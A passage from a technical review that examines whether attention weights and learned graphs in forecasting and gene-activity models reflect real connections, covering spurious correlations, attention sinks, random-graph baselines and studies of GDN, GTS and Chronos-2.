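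Transformers add a problem that the two papers don't cover. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token (word or piece of a word) often gets the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other language models, even though it carries little information. In image models, patches of plain background draw attention in the same way. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when the head has nothing useful to add, its weights must still go to some input. Training solves this by creating a "sink", an input whose value list is close to zero.

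The effect follows from a simple inequality, which *One Token Is Enough* (2026) sets out. The output for variable i is the weighted sum of the value lists vⱼ, and its length is limited by

‖Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ‖vⱼ‖

A sensor with a weight of 0.9 and a value list of length 0.01 contributes at most 0.009. A sensor with a weight of 0.1 and a value list of length 1 contributes 0.1, about eleven times as much, but the first sensor would look more important on the attention map.

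*Contribution Weights* (2026) disputes the idea that sinks do nothing. In Llama-8B, the value lists of sinks often point against those of ordinary words, and setting the sinks' value lists to zero turned the output of the affected heads towards the ordinary words. On this account, sinks suppress information. Either way, a large weight on a sink doesn't mean the model draws information from it.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value list before comparing it with R corrects for idle sinks. The average-product correction also helps if all variables attend to the same sink. Neither correction shows whether the input affects the prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which removing words with high attention often changed little, while removing words with low attention sometimes had drastic effects.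 The review describes such results as one reason researchers turned from reading attention to intervening in it.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure influence directly. Their image models divide a picture into 196 patches, and they remove one patch at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the right answer drops. They delete the patch completely because a grey square in its place could itself confuse the model. For sensors, the equivalent would be to delete one variable and see which forecasts get worse. But if two sensors sit side by side in a reactor, the model can use either one when the other is missing, so deleting them one at a time would make both look unimportant.

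*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and points out that most of the tests used classifiers, not models that generate text. Its experiments move 16–24% of the attention in text-generating models and check whether the models' behaviour changes in the predicted direction, which is a stricter test than checking whether it changes at all.

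### Series that drift together

Two series with no connection can be highly correlated if both change slowly. The British statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. In one of his examples, the share of marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate between 1866 and 1911, because both were falling. In a plant, sensors that slowly go out of calibration might produce the same effect. If a steady upward drift accounts for half the variance in each of two sensors' readings, and the rest is independent noise, the correlation between the readings is 0.5.

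This can happen even when the series have no trend. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Using a standard significance test, they found a relation in about three quarters of the pairs. The test assumes that each reading adds new information, but in a slowly changing series each reading mostly repeats the last one. If each reading is 0.99 times the previous one plus independent noise, 10,000 readings estimate the correlation between two such series only about as precisely as 100 independent readings would. Two unrelated sensors would then typically show a correlation of around 0.1, either positive or negative.

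A common remedy is to correlate the changes from one reading to the next instead of the readings themselves. This turns a steady drift into a constant, which has no effect on the correlation. It also removes real relations that act slowly, such as a tank that fills over several weeks, so computing R both ways is useful. One can estimate the correlations expected by chance by shifting one series in time by a random amount, which keeps the slow changes in each series but removes any real relation between them.

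Slow changes can also create a match between a model and data. Hadidi and colleagues showed this by reanalysing the same influential study, which used language models' internal activity to predict brain recordings of people reading or listening to stories. The study fitted its predictor on randomly chosen sentences and tested it on the rest, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both sets. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a predictor can do well by detecting that two sentences were presented at about the same time.

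Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that uses no information about language. It assigns similar lists of numbers to sentences close together in a passage and unrelated lists to sentences from different passages. On all three datasets, it did about as well as the language model GPT2-XL or better. When they held out whole passages for testing, the baseline's score dropped to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed above the baseline's, so the language model did capture something real, though much less than the first test suggested.

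A public comment on this work in *Open reviews* (2025) notes that the problem affects almost any time series. For sensors, the safest test data are whole days or weeks that the model hasn't seen. Otherwise, a model that has stored a drift shared by the sensors would forecast well and match R, even though the drift has nothing to do with the plant.

### Operating modes, delays and curves

A plant may run in several modes, and mixing their data can create a correlation. Suppose two sensors are unrelated within each mode, but both average 1 by day and −1 by night, with a variance of 1 around these averages. Their correlation over the whole recording is 0.5. Mixing can also hide a relation. If opening a valve reverses the effect of one sensor on another, the correlation could be 0.8 in one mode and −0.8 in the other, and about zero overall. Computing R separately for each mode solves this. The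 researcher can also average attention maps separately for each mode, but embeddings are the same in all modes, so their similarities can't match both versions of R.

Delays can have the same effect. If a flow rises and falls on a regular 40-minute cycle and reaches a second sensor 10 minutes after the first, the sensors' simultaneous readings have zero correlation. With a 20-minute delay, the correlation is −1. Lagged correlations detect the relation, but picking the best of many lags also raises the scores of unrelated pairs, so the shuffle test has to repeat the same search over lags.

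A curved relation may not show up in R at any lag. Electricity use rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning, so its correlation with temperature over a year can be near zero. Spearman's correlation doesn't help, because the relation changes direction. Mutual information can detect the relation because it measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the relation's shape.

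In all three cases, the model may be right and R wrong. A forecasting model can use delayed or nonlinear relations, so S will be high for some pairs with a low R. A poor match could mean the model has learned relations that R misses, so it is worth recomputing R with better methods before concluding that the model is wrong.

### Shared variables and the best of many layers

Fifty sensors give 1,225 pairs, but these pairs are not independent. Each pair shares a sensor with 96 others, and one unusual sensor affects 49 pairs. If the random errors of two pairs have a correlation of 0.05 when they share a sensor and zero otherwise, the 1,225 pairs estimate the average similarity about as precisely as 210 independent pairs would. The true margin of error is then 2.4 times what a standard formula gives. Cui and colleagues raise the same concern about their regression. A statistical test showed no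 such dependence in their data, but other data might differ. Shuffling whole variables accounts for the dependence automatically.

Choosing the layer or head after seeing the scores has a larger effect. Suppose chance alone scatters the scores around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 12 layers would then score about 0.16 on average, and the best of 480 heads about 0.30. Real heads resemble one another somewhat, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Gröger and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated random layers. The best score was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2, and correcting each layer's score separately before picking the best wasn't enough to remove the effect.

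Their shuffle test, which repeats the whole search for each shuffle, also gives a corrected score. For a score s and a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. They used it to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, grow more alike as they improve. The evidence for this hypothesis included CKA scores for the best-matching pair of layers.

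Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of language and image models on 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between the CKA scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Most of the apparent trend came from the larger models having more layers and longer lists. But the correlation stayed at about 0.85 for another score, which measures only whether two models agree on the nearest neighbours of each item. For sensors, one could check whether the five most similar sensors according to S are also the five most similar according to R. With 50 sensors, chance agreement would be about 10%.

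The best layer can also depend on how the data are split. In one of Hadidi and colleagues' datasets, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL predicted brain activity best when sentences from the same passage could appear in both the training and test data. The middle layers did best when whole passages were kept together. Across the 48 layers, scores from the two methods were negatively correlated (−0.60 to −0.86). A researcher who picked the best layer with the first method would have drawn conclusions from a layer that scored among the worst with the second.

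### Clusters in a plot

A flat plot of the embeddings can't show all the distances correctly. At most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another, but in 64 dimensions 65 points can be. Fifty random lists of 64 numbers are all about equally far apart, so any flat plot has to place some pairs closer together than others. Popular plotting methods such as t-SNE are designed to keep near neighbours together and give less weight to large distances. They can make random points look clustered, and the gaps between clusters may mean little.

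The simplest check is to plot random lists of the same size with the same settings. If they form similar clusters, the original plot is not evidence of structure. If they don't, the researcher should confirm that the members of a cluster are also closer to each other in the full lists.

### Similar scores from different mechanisms

Even a score free of all these errors can suggest a shared mechanism where there is none. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on photographs in which the position of one added pixel revealed the category. The networks learned to rely on the pixel alone, classifying images perfectly when it was present and at close to chance when it was absent.

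In one version, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels so that the distances between their positions followed the distances between categories in a normally trained network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the network trained with these pixels and the normal one was about as high as between two normal networks. When they put the pixels in unrelated positions, the score was much lower, though the network still relied on the pixel. They repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that relied only on a small added patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network that had learned to recognise the objects did.

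Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions to produce the match, but they argue that ordinary categories can have the same effect. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from aeroplanes and ships in all three, so a system that uses only colour and one that uses only shape could produce similar tables of distances. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* adds that the high scores are hard to reconcile with such networks' failure to account for most psychological experiments on vision.

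Similarly, neighbouring sensors in a plant may be of the same make, share a power supply and date from the same year. A model that groups them by their electrical noise could match the pipe diagram without learning anything about the water. To tell whether the model has learned about the water or only the noise, the researcher needs data in which the noise no longer follows the pipe layout, such as readings taken after the operator replaced some of the instruments. In the image experiments, the match disappeared when the test pictures lacked the pixel.

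A low S for two sensors also doesn't rule out that the model uses the link between them, because some features take up much more of a network's internal activity than others, even when it computes all of them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks that each learned to output two features of their input. Two networks that both computed whether certain sums were odd or even looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

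## Do forecasting models learn how sensors are really connected?

Many forecasting models for sensor networks contain a learned graph, which lists the sensors that each forecast draws on. Developers have often interpreted this graph as a map of how the sensors are really connected. Researchers can test this interpretation where they know something about the real connections. They can also replace the learned graph with a random one to see whether the forecasts get worse.

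### From embeddings to a graph

Deng and Hooi's Graph Deviation Network (GDN) links each sensor to the K others whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own. A table A stores this graph, with Aⱼᵢ equal to 1 if sensor j is one of sensor i's K neighbours and 0 otherwise. Cosine similarity is symmetric, but a link can still be one-way. For example, a flow meter can be among a valve's 30 closest sensors while at least 30 other sensors are closer to the flow meter than the valve is. The direction of a link therefore doesn't show which sensor affects the other.

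GDN then uses the embeddings and the last five readings to compute attention weights over each sensor's neighbours, and forecasts the next reading. To detect faults, it compares each forecast with the actual reading and rescales the error by what is normal for that sensor. It raises an alarm if the largest rescaled error passes a threshold.

Three other models from the same period build the graph differently. MTGNN gives each sensor two embeddings and scores pairs so that a link can run in only one direction, then keeps the K highest scores per sensor. GTS instead condenses each sensor's entire training record into a list of numbers and computes the probability of a link from each pair of lists. NRI works similarly but computes a new graph for every short window of data.

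### What developers have read into the graphs

Deng and Hooi plotted GDN's embeddings for WADI, a water-distribution testbed with 127 recorded variables, and coloured them by seven classes of sensor. Sensors of the same class tended to form local clusters. One tight cluster contained sensors that measure similar things in tanks with similar functions. Deng and Hooi took this as confirmation that the embeddings reflect how sensors behave.

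That is a reasonable conclusion about behaviour, but it isn't about connections. Tanks that do the same job in parallel, like the branch flows Z and W in the four-sensor plant, have similar readings because they share a supply or a pattern of demand. Neither tank needs to affect the other. If the graph links each sensor to its closest neighbours in this space, many links will join similar instruments.

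They also tested whether the graph helps to detect attacks. Linking every sensor to all the others lowered the F1 score from 0.57 to 0.51 on WADI and from 0.81 to 0.78 on SWaT, a smaller water-treatment testbed. Giving all neighbours equal weight lowered it further, to 0.48 and 0.68. These results suggest that detection works better with few neighbours than with many, and with unequal weights than with equal ones. They don't show that GDN picked the right neighbours, because no test replaced those neighbours with the same number of wrong ones.

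A few correct links are also weak evidence. In the staged attack described earlier, the valve's neighbours included the flow sensor that the attacker had tampered with. GDN keeps 30 of 126 possible neighbours for each sensor on WADI, so a random selection would include that flow sensor 24% of the time. The high attention weight on the flow sensor is better evidence, though a model that had learned only correlations could produce it too.

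In *Coupled Attention Networks for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied an attack on WADI in which someone opened a motorised valve to overflow a tank. Water flowed in, the tank level rose, and the pressure changed in the next stage of the plant. In their learned graph, the valve and the inflow meter were neighbours, as were the tank's level sensor and the pressure sensor. They write that this agreement with the actual relationships "proves the effectiveness of the global graph".

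Their model keeps 10 neighbours per sensor. If the links were random, a given pair would be linked in at least one direction about 15% of the time. The four sensors all lie along the path of the water, so a link within any of their six pairs would have looked right. The chance of finding two or more such links at random is about 23%. They do not list the link between inflow and tank level, which is an essential step in their account of the attack. A fair test would count hits and misses over all known connections.

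### Attention maps and future correlations

In iTransformer, attention replaces a fixed graph, and Liu and colleagues give a reason to expect its attention maps to resemble correlations. The model normalises each variable's list of numbers to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the dot product of two lists of length D is D times their correlation. The model then computes each attention score by multiplying a query and a key derived from these lists. The less the queries and keys differ from the original lists, the closer the scores are to plain correlations. Liu and colleagues claim only that the scores can "somewhat reveal" the correlation between variables.

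The architecture may also explain why the scores in deep layers look more like the correlations of the future series. After the last layer, iTransformer converts each variable's list directly into its forecast. Variables with similar futures therefore tend to need similar lists by then, and similar lists tend to get high scores. This resemblance is a sign that the model is working as a forecaster. In the case of solar plants, it can't be a sign that the model has found physical connections, because one plant's output has no effect on another's. The sun and the clouds are common causes of both.

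*VCformer* (2024) describes the same shift from past to future correlations in a model of exchange rates. The evidence is again a set of coloured maps for one randomly chosen case. The standard dataset has only 8 currencies, which gives 28 pairs to compare. Slowly drifting series such as exchange rates are also prone to spurious correlations. VCformer builds its attention scores from correlations at different time lags, so they resemble R partly by design.

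### Comparing learned links with roads

In 2021, Zügner and colleagues trained GDN, MTGNN, GTS and NRI on traffic speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area, repeating each run five times. They then correlated the learned link scores with the road-distance network, and the scores from different runs with each other.

| Model | Los Angeles: match with roads | Los Angeles: match between runs | Bay Area: match with roads | Bay Area: match between runs |
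|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.212 | 0.356 | 0.185 | 0.287 |
| MTGNN | −0.015 | −0.001 | −0.008 | 0.000 |
| GTS | −0.046 | 0.264 | −0.010 | 0.164 |
| GTS, rewarded for matching the roads | 0.523 | 0.493 | 0.684 | 0.704 |

Only GDN's graph resembled the road network at all, and the roads accounted for less than 5% of the variation in its scores. NRI, which ran only on the Los Angeles data, had a correlation of −0.24 with the roads. Its runs agreed with one another better (0.44), but its forecasts were about half as accurate as the other models'.

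The low agreement between runs makes a single graph hard to interpret. Retraining GDN on the same data from a different random start changes most of the graph's structure. Averaging the graphs from many runs would remove some of this noise, but it would raise GDN's match with the Los Angeles roads only to about 0.36 (0.212/√0.356). Runs agreed even less on the two water testbeds (0.25 for SWaT and 0.13 for WADI), where GDN's developers had presented its graph as an explanation of faults.

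The comparison leaves out how well R matches the road network. Traffic speeds at nearby sensors usually rise and fall together, so plain correlations might match the road network better than any of the learned graphs does.

### When the true graph is known

Road distance only approximates influence, so a poor match could be due to the reference rather than the model. Zügner and colleagues therefore also generated two datasets of 100 series each from graphs they had made. In the first, Diffusion, the series start as waves of random frequency and form five clusters, with many links within clusters and few between them. Each series takes in values from its neighbours after a delay of 10 time steps, so knowing the neighbours helps to predict it. In the second, DAG, each series is a weighted mix of the series with arrows pointing to it, plus noise.

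All four models failed to recover these graphs. The highest correlation with the truth was 0.04, for GDN on DAG. In the first dataset, the failure can't be due to a lack of information, because the mixing makes series in the same cluster correlate, so R should have a correlation above zero with the truth. On these graphs, S disagrees with both R and G.

Graphs that agreed between runs were not necessarily accurate. GDN's graphs for Diffusion had a correlation of 0.68 with each other and 0.00 with the true links. GDN may group series whose waves have similar frequencies, a pattern that would recur across runs but be unrelated to the links.

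GTS is the most surprising case. Its error on Diffusion was about half that of a standard recurrent network without a graph, but its graphs matched neither the true links (0.00) nor each other (0.01). The low error could be mistaken for strong evidence that GTS had found the links.

### Replacing the graph with a random one

To test what the learned graphs contribute, Zügner and colleagues removed the part of each model that learns the graph and instead used the road network, a random graph with about 30 links per sensor, or no graph. The table shows how each change affected the error of forecasts an hour ahead, compared with the same model using its learned graph. They did not run GDN without a graph.

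| Model | Data | Road network | Random graph | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTGNN | Los Angeles | −9.9% | 0.0% | +0.6% |
| MTGNN | Bay Area | −6.4% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| GTS | Los Angeles | +3.3% | +4.1% | +22.2% |
| GTS | Bay Area | +5.6% | +2.9% | +18.9% |
| GDN | Los Angeles | +4.9% | +3.7% | – |
| GDN | Bay Area | −2.3% | −1.3% | – |

MTGNN's learned graph helped its forecasts no more than a random one did. A better graph could have helped, since the road network cut the model's error by almost 10% in Los Angeles.

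GTS forecast much better with a graph than without one, but which graph it used made little difference. A random graph made its forecasts 3–4% worse, while removing the graph made them about 20% worse. On the Diffusion data, the figures were 7% and 92%. Zügner and colleagues conclude that the forecasting part of GTS benefits from having a limited number of links. This also explains how GTS could forecast so well on Diffusion with graphs unrelated to the true one. Many papers rely on comparing a learned graph with no graph. Here, that comparison would have made the whole improvement appear to come from the learned links.

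On the water testbeds, GDN's average error was lower with a random graph than with its own, by 17% on SWaT and 4% on WADI. Results varied too much between runs to show that the random graphs were better, but they were no worse. On both testbeds, GDN also forecast 12 steps ahead less accurately than separate networks that each saw a single sensor, though its developers designed it to detect faults one step ahead.

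The best result for a learned graph came from GTS on SWaT, where using a random graph instead raised the error by 24% and agreement between runs was 0.51. GTS may have found something specific to that plant, but Zügner and colleagues had no reference graph for SWaT, so they couldn't check whether the learned graph matched the plant's actual layout. On WADI, using a random graph raised GTS's error by less than 1%.

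### Why the links may be barely trained

Zügner and colleagues suspect that MTGNN's embeddings receive very little training. Training adjusts a parameter in proportion to how much a small change in it would alter the error. MTGNN keeps only the K highest scores for each sensor, so a small change in any other score doesn't affect the forecast, and training doesn't adjust that score. The scores it keeps pass through tanh, which levels off for large inputs. At an input of 3, its slope is only 0.01, so even these scores may get a hundredth of the usual correction.

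Zügner and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits their results well. MTGNN's graphs were unrelated across runs and no better than random ones, as we would expect if the embeddings stay close to their random starting values.

GDN avoids part of the problem because it also uses the embeddings to compute attention and the final forecast. Training can therefore shape the embeddings, but not through the graph, because each entry of A is 0 or 1 and a tiny change in a cosine almost never flips it. Training makes the embeddings describe their sensors, and the choice of neighbours is a side effect. This could explain why GDN's graph has a weak relation to the roads, where nearby sensors behave alike, and no relation to the true connections in the artificial data.

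Cini, Zambon and Alippi (2023), in *Sparse Graph Learning from Spatiotemporal Time Series*, make the same criticism of GDN and MTGNN and propose training the links directly. Their model gives each possible link a probability, draws random graphs and measures the forecasting error of each. For a single link with probability θ, let L₁ be the error with the link and L₀ the error without it. The expected error is

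θL₁ + (1 − θ)L₀

and its derivative with respect to θ is L₁ − L₀. If the link lowers the error from 3.2 to 3.1, the derivative is −0.1 and training raises its probability. With thousands of possible links, each draw gives only a noisy estimate of this difference, and much of the paper is about reducing that noise.

This method solves the training problem, but it rewards a link only for improving the forecast. If two redundant sensors sit side by side in a reactor, a link to the second improves the forecast very little, despite their physical closeness. But a link from Z to W would help if the model had no good reading of Y.

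### A useful graph instead of a true one

*Discrete Graph Structure Learning for Forecasting Multiple Time Series* (Shang, Chen and Bi, 2021), which introduced GTS, states that the model's graph is meant to improve forecasts, not to identify causes or recover a "ground-truth" network. The paper treats forecasting accuracy as the only reliable measure of the graph's quality and notes that the road network isn't necessarily the best guide to traffic.

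They also measured how much forecast accuracy fell when they pulled the learned graph towards a given one. One test used data from 42 measuring units on the US power grid. The grid's layout was not available, so the given graph linked each unit to its nearest neighbours, presumably judged by their readings. As they increased the reward for matching this graph, the average mismatch fell from 1.93 to 0.34, while the error rose by 16% for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and by 24% for those an hour ahead. On the traffic data, they could bring the learned graph quite close to the road network with only a slight loss of accuracy.

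The advantage of the learned graph over the road network is smaller than it first appeared. For forecasts of Los Angeles traffic half an hour ahead, Shang and colleagues reported an error of 2.65, compared with 3.15 for a similar model that uses the road network. They later found that their software calculated errors differently from the software used for the older result. Their corrected error is 3.01, which reduces the advantage from 16% to 4%. This is close to the 3% that Zügner and colleagues found when they gave GTS the road network.

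The reply is a fair defence of GTS, and it fits the finding that links can help without being real. But it gives up what makes a learned graph interesting to scientists, and it doesn't support developers who cite their graphs as evidence about a plant. The random-graph results also weaken the claim that the learned graph is useful, since most of the benefit to GTS on the traffic data came from having some limited set of links.

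### The water testbed in 2026

*GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Bello, Chiarlone and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the test for fault detection. It compared GDN with GCN, a simpler graph network that has no attention and uses whatever graph it is given. Each model ran on SWaT with several graphs. One was based on the plant and linked two sensors if they measure similar properties or belong to the same treatment stage. Another came from the Meinshausen–Bühlmann method, which predicts each sensor from all the others with a penalised linear regression and links it to the few sensors the regression keeps as predictors. The scores below resemble AUROC but allow for some imprecision about when an attack starts and ends.

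| Graph | GCN | GDN |
|---|---|---|
| Every sensor linked to every other | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Plant layout | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| GDN's learned graph | – | 0.85 |
| Meinshausen–Bühlmann | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Random | 0.82 | 0.83 |

GDN scored about the same with any graph. Bello and colleagues describe this as robustness, which helps an operator who doesn't know the layout. The similar scores also mean that good detection isn't evidence that the graph is right. A recurrent network with no graph scored 0.86, slightly higher than every version of GDN.

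Bello and colleagues conclude that an informative graph clearly helps GCN on SWaT. This is true of the Meinshausen–Bühlmann graph, but the plant layout did worse than a random graph, perhaps partly because it links all sensors in a stage whether or not water flows directly between them. The success of the Meinshausen–Bühlmann graph fits the four-sensor example, because regressing each sensor on all the others removes indirect relations. The best graph for GCN thus came from classical statistics, without a neural network. On a second dataset, twelve series from a mobile phone operator with no physical layout, the random graph gave GDN its best score. They report no margins of error, so the differences of 0.02 or 0.03 may be noise.

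They still recommend the plant layout because it makes attention easier to interpret. During an attack on one flow sensor, GDN's largest error was at a different flow sensor, and its strongest attention weights were between flow sensors. With other graphs, attention spread over unrelated sensors. But GDN can attend only to the neighbours its graph allows, and the layout already linked all sensors that measure similar properties. The pattern can help an operator find a fault, but it comes largely from the graph Bello and colleagues supplied, so it doesn't show that GDN learned the plant's connections from the data.

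### Forecasting without attention

Some forecasting models lose little accuracy when trained without attention. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (November 2026) studied PatchTST, a widely used model that cuts each series into short pieces and applies attention between them. When they switched off attention in the trained model, the average error over eight datasets rose by 14.4%. When they trained the model without attention from the beginning, the rest of the network learned to make up for most of the loss, and the error was only 2.0% higher than normal.

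The difference between these figures matters for any test that switches off part of a trained model. The other parts have adapted to receiving its output, so removing it disrupts them even if they could have learned to work without it. A large drop in performance shows that this model relies on attention, but not that the task requires it.

PatchTST processes each variable separately, so its attention maps don't show relations between sensors. Attention does connect variables in iTransformer, and Kim and Kim found that it matters more there. They divided the average damage from switching off attention by the average damage from switching off the feed-forward networks, which process each list of numbers on its own. The ratio was 0.45 for PatchTST and 1.32 for iTransformer, though iTransformer relied more on its feed-forward networks on four of the eight datasets. They did not retrain iTransformer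 without attention, so it may need attention less than the ratio suggests. They also cite a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, in which the attention layers of forecasting models often contributed little.

### Who attends to whom in Chronos-2

Even where attention between series improves a forecast, the improvement might come just from mixing the series together. In *Pooling Helps, Learned Weighting Hurts In-Context*, Fore, Inder and colleagues (October 2026) separated the effect of mixing from that of learned weighting in Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of series. They cite several studies as evidence that learned ways of combining series often add little over fixed or uniform ones. These studies include 2026 papers on spatial attention in traffic forecasting and on redundancy in pretrained time-series models.

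Chronos-2 forecasts a group of series together. In each of its 12 blocks, series i receives the update

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the model's current representation of series j over one short stretch of time, W is a learned table that determines what information passes between series, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. Fore and colleagues left W alone and replaced the weights in four ways:

- None: each series puts all its weight on itself, so no information passes between series.
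- Uniform: every series in the group gets the same weight.
- Row-shuffled: each series keeps its learned weights, including the weight on itself, but the weights on the others go to randomly chosen members of the group.
- Learned: the model runs as normal.

Suppose sensor Y puts a weight of 0.4 on itself, 0.3 on X, 0.2 on Z and 0.1 on W. A shuffle might give 0.1 to X, 0.3 to Z and 0.2 to W. Y still draws on itself as much as before, and its weights are just as uneven, but the other sensors no longer have the weights the model learned for them. If the forecast is equally good, it didn't depend on which sensor got which weight. People hope to learn from an attention map which sensors matter to which others, and the difference in forecast quality between shuffled and learned weights measures how much that information is worth. Fore and colleagues averaged the results over eight shuffles.

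The experiments used five networks: tide gauges on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, tide gauges on the Pacific coast, US climate stations, zones of a US electricity grid, and national electricity use in Central Europe. An ordinary group contained eight stations over the same period. An "in-context" group contained eight separate periods from one station, which served as examples for one another. The table shows how much each step reduced the error, as a percentage of the error with no exchange between series, for the shorter of two forecasting lengths.

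| Network | Group | None to uniform | Uniform to shuffled | Shuffled to learned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic tides | ordinary | 5.16 | 1.15 | 8.15 | 14.47 |
| Pacific tides | ordinary | 5.26 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 10.40 |
| Climate stations | ordinary | 1.79 | 0.04 | 1.52 | 3.35 |
| US grid zones | ordinary | 2.13 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 2.07 |
| European electricity | ordinary | 1.64 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 3.33 |
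| Atlantic tides | in-context | 7.59 | 2.00 | −1.85 | 7.74 |
| Pacific tides | in-context | 13.77 | 4.14 | −16.04 | 1.87 |
| Climate stations | in-context | 1.71 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 2.15 |
| US grid zones | in-context | −0.87 | 0.42 | −3.32 | −3.77 |
| European electricity | in-context | −0.05 | 1.19 | −8.17 | −7.02 |

Uniform mixing helped in 18 of the 20 cases, counting both forecasting lengths. W first transforms what each series passes on, so uniform mixing differs from adding the average of the other series. Replacing that step with a plain average made the forecasts far worse than they were with no exchange between series.

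In ordinary groups, the choice of which sensors to attend to made a clear difference only for tides. It did so at both lengths on the Atlantic coast and at the longer length on the Pacific coast, where it reduced the error by 6.9%. Fore and colleagues found no clear benefit for the climate and electricity networks. Shuffling an attention map from one of these networks would barely change the forecasts, even if the map looked structured.

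### Harm from the learned weights

For in-context groups, the learned weights clearly made the forecasts worse in 8 of 10 cases. In 4 of them, the complete model did worse than it would have by ignoring the other series. The worst case was European electricity at the longer length, where the weights added 18.6 percentage points to the error.

Fore and colleagues traced most of the harm to timing. Chronos-2 compares series at the same position in their windows, but the windows in these groups begin at arbitrary times, so one may start at high tide and another at low tide. When they chose windows a whole number of cycles apart, the average harm from the learned weights fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. As a control, they shifted the same windows by random amounts, and the harm rose back to 7.8 points. Even without aligned windows, making the weights uniform in the first block alone improved all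 ten in-context cases, by 7.2 points on average, though it made the ordinary tidal forecasts worse.

These groups show the risk of reading attention maps as networks. All eight series come from one station, so there are no connections between sensors to find. Chronos-2 still distributes its attention unevenly, and its forecasts are better when the attention is even.

### Highly correlated series and the tidal exception

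The learned weights did not clearly improve forecasts even when Fore and colleagues chose groups of series that correlated as strongly as possible with the target, where the weights might be expected to help most. The learned choice of which series to attend to raised the error by 2.5 points for electricity use, 0.0 for solar power and 0.2 for traffic, but none of these effects was clear. In groups chosen for the strongest negative correlations, the weights clearly worsened the electricity forecasts, raising the error by 4.4 points, and made no clear difference to the other two.

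If all the series in a highly correlated group carry nearly the same information, it makes little difference which one gets the most weight, just as sensors A and B in the reactor could stand in for each other. The lack of benefit in these groups therefore doesn't mean that the weights are random. But the model could forecast almost equally well whether attention followed the correlations exactly or ignored them, so a match between attention and R can have little to do with how well the model forecasts.

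Fore and colleagues can't explain why tides are the exception. Of the five networks, the tide gauges have cycles that are least in step, so the choice of which gauge a forecast draws on may matter more. That can't be the whole explanation, because the in-context groups are even less in step and the weights make their forecasts worse. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, since all the tests edited a finished model. As with PatchTST, a version trained with uniform weights from the start might make up some of the difference.

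The tidal result is still the best evidence here that a forecaster uses specific relations between sensors, but it doesn't show that those relations match the coast. Chronos-2 learned to combine series by training on artificial data, in which its developers imposed relations on separate series, so it has to infer how the gauges are related from the readings it is given. Its weights may therefore be closer to a well-chosen R for the past few days than to a stored map of G. One could test this by checking whether the weights match the order in which the tide reaches the gauges better than lagged correlations do.

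## Does attention in gene-activity models show regulation or only co-expression?

Biologists routinely silence one gene at a time in cells and record which other genes respond, so they can compare a model's attention with the effects of real interventions. Researchers can rarely set one variable in a water treatment plant or road network to a new value and watch how the others change.

### Regulation, co-expression and silenced genes

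A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA, which the cell usually uses to make a protein. Proteins called transcription factors regulate other genes by attaching to DNA near them and raising or lowering their activity. The reference structure, G, lists which factors act on which genes. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules of each gene in thousands of separate cells. In the resulting table, each gene is a variable and each cell is one recording.

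Two genes are co-expressed if their activity correlates across cells, so co-expression is R. Genes can be co-expressed without either one regulating the other. One transcription factor may drive both, as Y drives Z and W in the four-sensor plant. Both genes may be active only in muscle cells, so they correlate in any tissue that mixes muscle with other cell types. The instrument also captures more molecules from some cells than from others, which makes many unrelated genes appear to rise and fall together.

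CRISPR interference blocks the copying of one chosen gene. Comparing treated cells with untreated ones shows which other genes respond. These include genes affected indirectly, as X affects Z in the four-sensor plant, but not genes that correlate with the blocked gene only through a shared cause.

### Why attention looked like a map of regulation

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers that learned from about 30 million cells each. scGPT receives a cell's genes with their activity levels, some of them hidden, and predicts the hidden levels. Geneformer receives the genes in order of activity and predicts which genes are missing from the list. Both therefore have to predict some genes from others. In a post about his tests of these models, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov describes the idea that attracted biologists: if a model has learned that gene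 A regulates gene B, the attention weight between them should be high, and the whole attention map should be a regulatory network.

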